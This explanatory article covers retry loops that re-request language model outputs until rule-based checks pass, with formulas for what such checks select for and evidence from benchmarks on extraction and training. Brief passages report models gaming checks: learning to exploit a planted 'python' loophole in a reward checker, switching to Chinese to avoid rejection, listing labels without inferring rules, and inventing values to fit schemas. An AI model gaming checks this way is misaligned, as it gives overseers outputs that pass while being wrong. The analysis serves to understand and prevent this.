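# Retrying language model outputs until rule-based checks pass, and what that selects for

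## What a validate-and-retry loop is

A validate-and-retry loop is a program that checks a language model's output against fixed rules and requests a new output whenever the last one fails. The rules are simple enough for a program to apply without help. For example, it can check that the text parses as data, that every required field is present, that no field exceeds its length limit, and that each claim has a citation that leads to a real document. Developers usually put the loop between a model and another program that uses the model's answers, such as a database or a billing system.

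The loop can work because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A language model writes in tokens, text fragments often shorter than a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ in one word or in the whole answer. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, says that retrying exactly the same thing "might sound silly" but can work because of this randomness.

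A person can read past most of this variation, but a parser, the program that turns text into data, cannot. Many applications request answers in JSON, a text format that puts names and values between curly braces, and a JSON parser fails on a missing brace, a stray comma or a polite sentence before the data. Usually the application also has a schema, which describes the fields the data must contain and the values each may take. An answer can be valid JSON and still not fit the schema. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), developers had long worked around such failures with open-source tools, careful prompting and repeated requests.

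### One loop, step by step

Suppose a program sends a model a company's annual report and asks for the latest financial year, that year's revenue in millions of dollars, and the passage that gives both. The relevant sentence is "Revenue rose to $412 million in 2024, from $388 million in 2023."

A second program, the validator, accepts or rejects each output by fixed rules, and the same output always gets the same result. Here it has four rules: the output must parse as JSON; it must contain a numeric revenue, a four-digit year and a passage; the passage must be at most 30 words long; and the passage must appear verbatim in the report.

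On the first attempt the model finds the right revenue, the right year and the right sentence, but leaves off the closing brace. The parser fails, the validator rejects the output, and the program requests another. The second attempt is well-formed JSON, again with 412 and 2024, but the model has copied out the whole surrounding paragraph, 74 words of it. The validator rejects that too. The third attempt looks like this:

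```json
{
  "revenue": 412,
  "year": 2023,
  "passage": "Revenue rose to $412 million in 2024, from $388 million in 2023."
}
```

The third attempt parses, has all the fields, and includes a 12-word passage that occurs in the report. The validator accepts it and the loop ends, so the database now records revenue of $412 million for 2023, when the company took $388 million. The loop worked as designed, but it rejected two outputs with the right year and kept one with the wrong year. The third attempt is a wrong-but-valid output, meaning that it passes every rule but is still wrong.

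The sequence is contrived. A loop with the same rules could just as easily discard a wrong year and keep a right one, since the rules only require the year to have four digits.

Every retry loop generates an output, validates it, and generates another if it fails, until one passes or the attempts run out. If the attempts run out, the program can return no answer (abstention) or raise an error and leave the calling program to handle it.

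### Three ways to get an output that passes

In blind resampling, the program resends the original prompt unchanged, without the failed outputs, so each attempt is an independent draw. The rules only filter what the model would have written anyway. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building applications on language models, describes a hook that can do this. The hook resends a request after a rejected response, up to 100 times per step, and adds only the accepted response to the conversation history.

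In feedback repair, the program adds the failed output and the validator's error message to the prompt. In the example, the second request would contain the broken JSON and the parser's error, and the third would contain the 74-word passage and the limit it broke. LlamaIndex, another Python framework, has a simple version in its worked example *Reflection Workflow for Structured Outputs*. The new prompt repeats the old one, then adds the earlier output, the error it caused, and an instruction to try again and return only valid JSON. The attempts are no longer independent, because each retry's prompt includes the previous failed output.

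Constrained decoding restricts the output while the model is writing it. Before each token is sampled, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. OpenAI does this by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what, and checking it after every token. For a schema with a single field called "value", the output can begin with an opening brace, but another opening brace is not allowed after `{"val`. With this method, the missing brace in the first attempt could occur only if the output were cut short. The wrong year could still occur, because 2023 and 2024 are both valid numbers. Constrained decoding is not itself a loop, but a developer can add one to enforce rules that a schema cannot express.

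### From form to fact

The rules in the example test much less than the program's owner wants to know. Checks on an output can be ordered from those that test its form to those that test its truth, and the third attempt would pass most of them, but not those at the truth end.

| Check | In the company report example | Can a fixed rule decide it? | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output parses | The text is valid JSON | Yes | Passes |
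| It matches the schema | All three fields are present, with the right types and lengths | Yes | Passes |
| Its fields agree with each other | The revenue and the year both appear in the passage | Yes | Passes |
| The cited source exists | The annual report is on file | Yes, by looking it up | Passes |
| The quoted words occur in the source | The passage is in the report, word for word | Yes, by matching text | Passes |
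| The source supports the claim | The report gives $412 million as the revenue for 2023 | Rarely; somebody has to read it | Fails |
| The claim is true | The company did take $412 million in 2023 | Only against an independent record | Fails |

A structural check tests the form of an output, such as its syntax, schema, length, required fields, or whether a citation is present or resolves. A factual check tests whether what the output says is true, or whether its source supports it. Matching a quotation against a text falls somewhere in between, because it compares strings to establish one small fact, whether the source contains those words.

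That comparison takes very little code. Instructor is a Python library for getting structured data out of models. The example in its *Validation and Reasking* has a model extract a claim and a supporting quotation from a short text about the Python language. The validator normalizes the spacing in the quotation and the source, then checks whether the source contains the quotation. If it doesn't, the library sends the model an error message saying so and requests a correction. The validator never compares the claim with the quotation, so a model could pair a genuine sentence with a claim that contradicts it and still pass.

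*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) narrows that gap a little. Its catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule engines includes two measurements for every value a model extracts: whether the value's quotation occurs verbatim in the source, and whether the value occurs in the quotation. The second would catch a revenue figure that the model made up. It would not catch the wrong year in the example, because the sentence about revenue also mentions 2023. Financial reports contain many sentences that compare one year with another.

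To reject the third attempt because it is wrong, someone has to read the sentence and see that 412 belongs to 2024. A carefully written pattern could catch this one phrasing, but companies phrase such sentences in many ways, so the step generally needs judgement from a person or a second model. Instructor lets a developer attach a rule written in code (a name must contain a space) and a rule written in English for a model to judge ("don't say objectionable things") to a field in the same way, and a failure of either can trigger a retry. But a model's judgement may change from run to run, so a model in this role is not a validator in the sense used here. Handschuh and colleagues keep the two kinds of check separate. Their rules accept a statement on evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation found in the source, while a model's confidence is recorded but doesn't decide acceptance.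 Where a criterion needs judgement, a judge returns yes, no or unclear, and "unclear" is kept distinct from a failed request and from a reply in the wrong format.

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false, for example when a company later restates the accounts that the claim cites. A fixed rule can check whether a claim is true only if the correct answer is already recorded somewhere, such as in a database of corrected filings, or if a program can compute it.

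### Retry loops in common software

Developers rarely have to write such a loop themselves, but "retry" in the documentation can also refer to other things. Pydantic's documentation lists eight meanings within one run of an agent, a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools. Several of these involve re-sending a request after a dropped connection or a rate limit, which has nothing to do with what the model wrote. Pydantic uses "output retry" for feedback repair, in which the framework returns the final answer to the model with the reason it failed. By default, the framework allows one output retry, for two attempts in all, and raises an error if both fail.

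LangChain, another agent framework, also retries by default. LangChain's *Structured output* recommends letting the model's provider enforce the schema where it can. Otherwise, the framework validates the output, sends any error back to the model and requests another attempt, unless the developer switches this off. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* describes the same procedure in four steps (catch the error, turn it into feedback, add the feedback to the prompt, ask again), but Instructor's default number of retries is zero, so the developer has to raise it. The LlamaIndex example stops after three attempts.

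Other packages offer retrying as one of several remedies. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists actions a developer can choose for a failed check: send a new request that names the failed criterion, repair the output with code, remove the offending field, or return no output (abstention). AWS describes a flow for its Bedrock service in which a model rewrites a rejected response using the validator's findings, and the service validates it again. An ambiguous response instead goes back to the user with a request for clarification.

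Providers now do part of this work by enforcing the output format themselves. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, says that developers who use the feature no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. For the older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, the guide still advises using a validation library and possibly retrying. It also warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may invent values to do so.

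A rule can also test for much less than its author intended. An older LangChain tutorial, *Complex data extraction with function calling*, has a playful example. According to the error message, every answer must open with a rhyming advertisement for a model called Llama V3, but the code checks only whether the answer contains the word "llama". The model's answer in the printed run does rhyme, though an unrhymed answer containing that word would also have passed.

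Two more examples from the official documentation are meant to show the loop working, but they raise a harder problem. In the first, from LangChain, a model has to turn the review "Amazing product, 10/10!" into a rating from 1 to 5 and is instructed not to make up any values. It returns 10. The validator rejects this with an error message that the number should be at most 5, and the model then returns 5, which passes. The conversion is defensible, since both numbers are the top of their scales. But the validator would also have accepted a 2, or an empty rating, which the schema allows.

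The other example, from Instructor, has the input "Product: Pen, Price: -5" and a schema that requires a price above zero. A model that copies the price faithfully will fail on every attempt, and each retry gives it another chance to replace that price with one that passes. The input contains no other price, so the model has to supply the replacement itself. The seller may have meant 5 and typed the minus sign by mistake, but neither the model nor the validator can check.

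In both cases the loop does what its developers built it to do, and more outputs pass with it than without it. Whether more outputs are also correct depends on how much more likely a correct output is to pass the rules than a wrong one.

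## Working out what a check selects for

Blind resampling is simple enough to analyze exactly. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, its base accuracy on that question, π, is 0.6. "Correct" refers only to content, so an output with the right revenue but a missing brace counts as correct, even though no parser can read it. The validator's true pass rate, T, is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false pass rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

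### The accuracy of the first accepted output

Suppose the model answers the question 1,000 times, giving 600 correct outputs and 400 wrong ones, and the validator has a T of 0.95 and an F of 0.30. It accepts 570 of the correct outputs and 120 of the wrong ones. A loop that returns the first accepted output is drawing at random from outputs like those 690, so its answer is correct with probability 570/690, or about 83%. In symbols:

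accuracy of returned outputs = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

The bottom of the fraction is the share of all attempts that pass. Here it is 69%, so the loop needs about 1.4 attempts on average. In general:

expected number of attempts = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) give both formulas for this procedure, which they call rejection sampling, in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. A perfect check, which accepts every correct output and no wrong one, raises accuracy to 100% after an average of 1/π attempts. If the check's verdict is independent of correctness, accuracy stays at π, however many outputs the check rejects.

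The accuracy formula does not include the number of failed attempts. An output that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, because both were drawn independently from the same distribution and met the same rules.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. Before the check the odds in the example are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Among the accepted outputs they are 570 to 120, or 4.75. The check has multiplied them by 0.95/0.30, about 3.2, which is the pass ratio:

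odds after the check = π/(1 − π) × T/F

Doctors use the same rule to interpret test results. *Likelihood ratios*, an article for clinicians, defines the likelihood ratio of a positive test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is the same as T/F. The article gives the prevalence of one form of glaucoma as about 2.5% among south Indians over 40. If a test for it had a ratio of 10, a positive result would raise the probability of disease only to about 20%, since odds of 1 to 39 become 10 to 39. Similarly, when a model rarely answers a question correctly, an output that passes a check can still be more likely wrong than right. With a pass ratio of 3.2, a base accuracy of 20% rises to 44%, so most returned outputs are still wrong.

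Accuracy depends on T and F only through their ratio, but the average number of attempts depends on their size. At a base accuracy of 60%, a check with T = 0.95 and F = 0.095 gives an accuracy of 94% after 1.6 attempts on average. A much stricter check with T = 0.10 and F = 0.01 has the same ratio, so it also gives 94%, but it takes nearly 16 attempts on average.

Dorner and colleagues tested their formula on a small set of grade-school maths questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. They estimated T and F from the samples, predicted the accuracy, and compared the prediction with a simulated loop. The two agreed closely, and in one example with a visible gap, it stayed below one percentage point. But the simulated loop drew from the same 1,000 answers used for the estimates, so the agreement is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the assumptions hold.

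Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had each of 12 models verify every model's answers, including its own, and had the answering model retry until the verifier accepted, for up to ten attempts. From a single round of verdicts, they computed what they call verifier gain, the accuracy among accepted answers minus the base accuracy. Verifier gain predicted how much retrying improved accuracy across the 144 pairs, and the correlation was stronger at ten attempts than at three. The verifiers in both studies were language models. The formula also applies to fixed rules, since it uses only T, F and π, but those models' values of T and F do not carry over.

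### Three checks at a base accuracy of 60%

The true and false pass rates in this table are invented, to show how differently three plausible checks can behave on the same question.

| Check | T | F | Pass ratio (T/F) | Attempts that pass | Accuracy of returned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 90% | 60% |
| Arithmetic check | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 69% | 83% |
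| Rule against hedging | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 62% | 48% |

The format check rejects one output in ten for errors such as a missing brace. If the model is no more likely to make these errors when its answer is wrong, the check removes the same fraction of correct and wrong outputs, so accuracy stays at 60%.

An arithmetic check might require the line items on an invoice to add up to the total. A misread figure usually makes the check fail. Some wrong outputs still pass, because two errors cancel or the mistake is in a date, which the sum doesn't involve. A few correct outputs fail, perhaps because of a rounding difference.

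The rule against hedging rejects any answer that contains words such as "approximately" or "unclear". Its author may only have wanted crisp answers. But if the source gives a range or leaves the matter open, a correct answer has to be hedged, and the model's wrong answers will tend to be the confident ones. The loop rejects half of the correct outputs and a fifth of the wrong ones, and retries until an output contains none of the banned words. Accuracy falls to 48%, so the system's owner would do better without the rule.

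The arithmetic check and the rule against hedging pass similar shares of attempts, 69% and 62%. A developer who watched only the pass rate could not tell that one of them was doing harm.

Validators do reject correct outputs. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) describes a schema in which every identifier has to begin with a lower-case letter. When asked for the identifier of an entity whose name was a street address, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models returned `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name but fails because it begins with a digit. An identifier such as `building_888_7th_avenue` would pass, but nothing in the task indicates that the model should choose it. The pen with a price of −5 in Instructor's documentation is a more extreme case. If a correct output must copy the price faithfully, T is zero and every output that passes is wrong.

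Subtracting π from the accuracy formula gives the change that a check makes:

change in accuracy = π(1 − π)(T − F) / (share of attempts that pass)

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent expression in a different way. Accuracy rises if T − F, which statisticians call Youden's index, is positive, meaning that a correct output is more likely to pass than a wrong one, and falls if it is negative. The size of T − F is a poor guide to how much accuracy changes. A check with T = 0.35 and F = 0.05 and a check with T = 0.95 and F = 0.65 both have a difference of 0.30, but at a base accuracy of 60%, the stricter one gives 91% and the looser one 69%. The stricter check also takes about 4.3 attempts on average, against 1.2 for the looser one.

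### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

Developers who add retries often find that their systems work better, and they are usually right, even when the check has a pass ratio of exactly 1. For example, a system might receive 100 requests and produce outputs that pass a schema 70% of the time and are correct 60% of the time, whether or not they pass. The pass rate is realistic. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models against schemas stated in the prompt, and about 72% of the 3,997 attempts passed (1,126 failed). Those attempts included retries made with an error message. Verma did not score whether the content was correct, so the 60% is an assumption.

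With no retries, the system returns 70 answers, of which 42 are right and 28 wrong, and 30 requests get nothing. If it retries every failure until an answer passes, it returns 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The user gets 18 more right answers, but 60% of the returned answers are right in both cases.

The extra answers come from replacing the 30 rejected outputs, of which 18 were right in content and 12 were wrong. On average, the retries produce another 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, in a form that the parser can read. If a few lines of code could have repaired the original 30, for example by adding the missing brace, the system would have gained the same number of right and wrong answers without calling the model again.

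Retries help this system answer more requests correctly, but they do not make the answers it returns more accurate. The share of requests that get a right answer rises from 42% to 60%, while the share of returned answers that are right stays at 60%. An evaluation that scores missing answers as wrong will show only the first figure, which may well be reported as accuracy. It will not show that wrong answers rise from 28 to 40. That rise may not matter if a person reads every answer, but it matters a good deal if the answers go straight into a billing system, where a missing value is easier to notice than a false one.

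Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for right answers delivered within a fixed number of attempts. It multiplies the accuracy of accepted outputs by the chance that at least one attempt passes:

right answers per request = accuracy of accepted outputs × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of attempts that pass and N is the number of attempts allowed. In the schema example, a single retry already delivers about 55 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Iyengar also proves that the number of right answers never falls as N grows. The proof holds for any check, including a harmful one, as the three invented checks show:

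| Check, per 100 requests | No retries | Retrying until an output passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | 54 right, 36 wrong, 10 unanswered | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Arithmetic check | 57 right, 12 wrong, 31 unanswered | 83 right, 17 wrong |
| Rule against hedging | 30 right, 32 wrong, 38 unanswered | 48 right, 52 wrong |

Under the rule against hedging, retries add 18 right answers, the same gain as in the schema example, so a team that compared its loop with and without retries would conclude that the loop was a success. The team would get better results by deleting the rule and taking the first output every time, which would give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones from 100 calls to the model. The loop needs about 161 calls.

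With the arithmetic check, accuracy is already 83% before any retry (57 of the 69 returned answers are right). The check improves accuracy by withholding answers, and the retries then replace most of the withheld answers with answers of the same quality as those already returned. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes a related point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Resampling cannot lower the probability that a wrong program passes, so it cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling, whatever the computing budget.

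### Where the formula stops applying

The derivation assumes one question and independent attempts. In a mixed batch of questions, the hard ones fail more often and take up more of the retries, so average values of T, F and π can be misleading. Independence also requires real variation between attempts. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and a developer who sets it to zero may get nearly the same rejected output every time.

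Feedback repair gives up independence, so the accuracy of the next attempt depends on whether the last output was right or wrong. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a similar process, in which a model repeatedly revises its own previous answer:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (chance of keeping a right answer) + (1 − old accuracy) × (chance of correcting a wrong one)

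For example, 60% of the outputs that the format check rejected are correct in content. If the model keeps a right answer 95% of the time while fixing the brace, and happens to correct a wrong one 20% of the time, the accuracy of the second attempt is 65%. If those rates are 80% and 10% instead, the accuracy is 52%. These rates are invented too. T, F and π are the same in both cases, so the pass ratio cannot predict this accuracy.

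The error message can also change T and F. A model told that its answer must not contain "approximately" can delete the word and leave everything else alone, whereas blind resampling passes only when a new answer happens not to use it. After the message, almost any answer can pass, either with its content unchanged or with a false precision it did not have before.

### Training on accepted outputs

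Developers can also use a check to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the strength of this penalty is called the regularization.

Dorner and colleagues show that this training and a retry loop lead to the same distribution over outputs as the training penalty shrinks. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of every passing output by e^(1/β), leaves the probabilities of failing outputs unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 1 the multiplier is about 2.7. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and failing outputs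 almost disappear. Every passing output gets the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. As β approaches zero, the model approaches the original model's distribution over passing outputs, which is the distribution blind resampling draws from.

The three invented checks would therefore have the same effects in training. A model trained to this limit on the arithmetic check would be right 83% of the time on the first attempt, one trained on the format check 60%, and one trained on the rule against hedging 48%. Removing the rule against hedging afterwards would not bring back the hedged answers, because the model would no longer write them. Dorner and colleagues connect their result to a finding by Xiong and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs gives results competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward. The proof applies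 to the optimum of the training objective, which an actual training run may not reach.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from such training comes from answer format. The models had trained on maths problems, and Lyu tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Scoring programs often look for the answer inside a marked box. The original models mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences, while the trained models more often used the box. On 500 science questions, one model's measured accuracy rose by 30.6 percentage points after training when the scoring program read only the box, but by 9.8 points when it also read answers in the text of the same outputs. Across four pairs of original and trained 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain came from the format. The effect was almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter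 pair trained by another method, whose original model already used the box when asked.

A reward for format alone can still raise measured accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained a maths model with a reward for correctly formatted solutions and no information about the answers. For about 15 training steps, its accuracy kept pace with that of a model rewarded for correct answers, then levelled off. The scoring may partly explain this. If a grader has to extract the answer before marking it, an unreadable solution counts as wrong, so a format check has a pass ratio above 1 by definition. Better formatting then raises measured accuracy, at least until the model has learned the format.

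Random errors in a check have a different effect from fixed ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed a common training algorithm with a check that sometimes gives the wrong verdict by chance. They predict that accuracy will climb towards 100% if T is greater than F, drift if the two are equal, and decay towards zero if T is smaller. When they trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy on held-out problems rose when T was greater than F and fell when T was smaller, as predicted.

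The prediction of 100% differs from the 83% for the arithmetic check because the errors arise differently. When errors are random, a wrong program passes only some of the time, so over many attempts it earns less reward than a right one, and training can favor the right one. A validator's errors are fixed, so a wrong but valid output earns the full reward every time, just as a correct one does, and training on that reward doesn't favor the correct output.

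In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards and found that this distinction matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or ruin it. In one of the experiments they review, Egashira and colleagues altered a rule-based arithmetic checker so that it wrongly accepted outputs containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with the intact checker. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

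According to the synthesis, rule-based checkers without planted flaws usually err by rejecting correct answers. On maths questions, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, most often rejected over language, formatting or notation. Small choices in the code make a large difference. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that the problem grows with the model's ability, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match by rule.

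In a blind retry loop, false rejections of this kind add time, but accuracy stays high. If the base accuracy is 60% and 99% of accepted answers are correct, the pass ratio is 66. Training on the same checker causes further problems. In one study in the synthesis, a model trained with the false rejections left in scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers repaired them. Models also learn to avoid rejection in ways unrelated to the problem. One model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

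Gupta and Joshi find the opposite error in checks that test a substitute for what their writers care about. In one logic benchmark, the task is to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer labels each example correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels without finding any rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

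The accurate maths and science checkers in the synthesis all compare an answer with a key prepared in advance. A retry loop in a working product seldom has a key, because a program that already had the answer would have little reason to ask a model for it. Without a key, the loop's rules can examine only the output and any available documents or records.

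## Choosing checks for data, queries and code

A developer choosing a check needs to know what share of the outputs that pass it are wrong, which the pass rate doesn't measure. Several recent studies measured this share or published figures from which it can be calculated. It ranges from well under 1% to more than 70%, depending on the check and the task.

### Schemas

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data into a given schema. Each task has a source, a question about it, a schema, and a reference answer that people wrote and a model cross-checked. The sources are Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The models received them all as text, so the results do not depend on how well a model handles images or sound. An output that does not fit the schema scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of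 values that exactly match the reference.

| Source | Tasks | Most accurate model | Outputs that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Values wrong in outputs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | about 15% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | about 32% |
| Meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | about 72% |

The last column follows from the two before it because outputs that fail the schema score zero. The scoring is strict and gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for a correct list in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, the three models score 88.4%, 83.7% and 46.4%, so strictness explains some of the gap but not most of the errors on meetings. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to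 35", which satisfies any schema that only requires text.

The model that passes more often can be the less accurate one. On the meetings, Nemotron 3 Nano fitted the schema 99.1% of the time but got only 15.2% of the values right. Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted the schema less often but got more values right.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, ran a similar test on 995 synthetic office emails, such as sick notes and equipment requests. The best model in each benchmark got every value right in only about half of its outputs (52% of the emails, 52.6% of the text tasks). Tenckhoff and colleagues also found that, across all models, 1,597 outputs failed outright when only the prompt described the schema, compared with 18 when the software also enforced it during generation. Yet with enforcement, the number of completely correct outputs fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646,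 and the number of wrong values and superfluous fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. The drop in outright failures must therefore have been offset by at least as many additional outputs with errors.

Both benchmarks use tasks that researchers prepared. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) instead started from requests that users of a web-scraping library had made. They had GPT-5-nano answer the requests and discarded every output that did not fit its schema. Three of the researchers then compared 100 of the valid outputs with the web pages. They edited 77 of them, changing 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). Working from the model's draft may have led them to leave some errors uncorrected.

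A schema failure may also have little to do with the model's answer. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran five business tasks on the same model through six Python setups, for a total of 5,400 runs. Nearly every output fitted the schema with three of the frameworks, but only 68.4% did overall. A rejection caused by the surrounding software doesn't show whether the answer was right. Automated scoring still flagged many of the outputs that fitted the schema, especially in data extraction and questions about company policy, although no person has yet reviewed the flags.

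### Why type and range rules catch so little

A schema can also restrict a value's type and range, for example by requiring revenue to be a positive number below a million. A wrong revenue figure will usually pass this check too, because models often go wrong by taking a different figure from the same document, and that figure tends to have the same type and a similar size. In the company report, 388 would pass just as 412 does.

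*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) uses "right number, wrong account" for claims in which an agent copied or calculated a number correctly but attached it to the wrong company, item, period or unit. The paper tested agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 540 questions about American company filings, and this error accounted for between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's faulty claims. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares in the games publisher Take-Two. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the whole group held 2,854,645. A rule that every number must occur in the source would accept the answer, because 256 is in the filing. On questions about such groups, about 91% of claims had the right digits, but fewer than half attached them to the right thing.

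Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, used a model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause, and no person checked the sorting. In 145 of them the agent had relied on missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and in 32 it had used the wrong definition or method. Only two contained an arithmetic or accounting error. One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. A check that only looks for an ordinary percentage would accept either figure.

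Suppose a range rule accepts every correct value and rejects 5% of the wrong ones. Its pass ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and it raises a base accuracy of 60% to 61%.

Range rules are more useful against errors of scale, but they can miss those too. In the NumTrace audit, Claude Opus 5.5 misread a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as $0.54 million. A range rule could miss this error because half a million dollars is an ordinary figure in a table of executives' deferred pay.

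A narrower range catches more errors, but it also rejects some true values. If revenue has to be within 20% of last year's, every correct reading will fail for a company that doubled its revenue. The loop then returns either nothing or a misreading that falls within the range.

### Totals, check digits and second records

A rule about form can detect factual errors if the output contains the same information twice. For example, the arithmetic check on invoices works because the printed total repeats information in the items. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar equations for several types of document. An invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, less any discount. Each balance on a bank statement should equal the previous balance plus credits and minus debits, with any adjustments. Net pay should equal gross pay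 less deductions, plus additions.

Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, extracted the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka from seven volumes of tables. They had no correct dataset to compare with, so they used the budget's own totals, which appear at every level and sometimes in two places. Of 2,311 checks on these totals, 1,952 passed (84%). Checks that a total matched in both places passed more often (93% to 98%, depending on the volume) than checks that detailed items added up to their total (74% to 85%). A failed check also gives the page and row of the discrepancy, so a program can extract only that part again.

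Checking the sum is informative only if the model copied the total from the document. If the model calculated the total itself, the check will pass even when the items were misread. The check also misses errors that affect all the figures alike, such as reading last year's column instead of this year's, because both columns add up. Other errors cannot be detected at all. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted 1,942 errors in financial statements by changing one figure at a time, but excluded 119 because the altered figure could not be distinguished from the original.

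The document itself may be inconsistent. If a supplier added up an invoice incorrectly, a faithful copy fails the check on every attempt, as with the pen's negative price. A loop that keeps failing on one document should therefore send that document to a person.

Check digits build redundancy into a single number. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, includes two digits computed from all the others. A single misread digit always makes the check fail, and a made-up number has about a 1% chance of passing. But an invoice may show both the supplier's account and the customer's, and if the model picks the wrong one, the IBAN still passes.

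Comparing a value with a second record kept somewhere else is a stronger check. FinVerify, built by Guan and colleagues, uses a language model to identify the figures behind an answer and then applies fixed rules to them. In one test, FinVerify could compare these figures with the machine-readable data that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It accepted 484 correct answers and one wrong one, and rejected 94 of the 96 wrong answers, a pass ratio of roughly 90. In two other tests, much the same system had only the passage and table that came with the question. The published accuracies for those tests imply pass ratios of about 1.6 and 1.2, so the check was nearly useless without an independent record.

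A working product rarely stores the value it needs from the model, but it may store neighboring values. Suppose the database in the annual report example already holds 2023 revenue of $388 million. The loop can then request revenue for both 2023 and 2024 and require the 2023 figure to match. This rule would have rejected the third attempt, which gave 412 for 2023. A match also makes the 2024 figure more credible, because a model that reads the wrong table or unit will usually get both years wrong.

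### Lists of real options

A list of permitted values helps when its entries correspond to real things. If a field accepts only the numbers of existing customers, an invented customer number fails, although another customer's number still passes. If a field accepts only "low", "medium" or "high", any wrong answer the model is likely to give is also on the list, so it passes.

A closed list causes trouble when the right answer is not on it. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, studied a system in which a model turns a written request into an electronic circuit. The system supports 38 component types and corrects harmless variants such as "rezistor". One request called for a relay (a switch operated by an electromagnetic coil), which is not among the 38.

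The system refused the request and returned an error naming the missing type. If it had substituted the closest supported type, an ordinary switch, the circuit would have passed the type check and run in the simulator without error. But an ordinary switch has no coil, so the user would have received a simulation of a different circuit, with no sign of the change. The system handled a Zener diode the same way, and the study counts both refusals as failures. They lower the success rate by 2 in 150 but avoid two wrong outputs that would have passed the checks.

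A retry loop also needs an option such as "none of these" for requests whose right answer is not on the list.

### Running the output

Running a query, circuit or program tests it against facts that its text does not contain. For example, a database rejects a query that names a column it doesn't have, even if the name is plausible.

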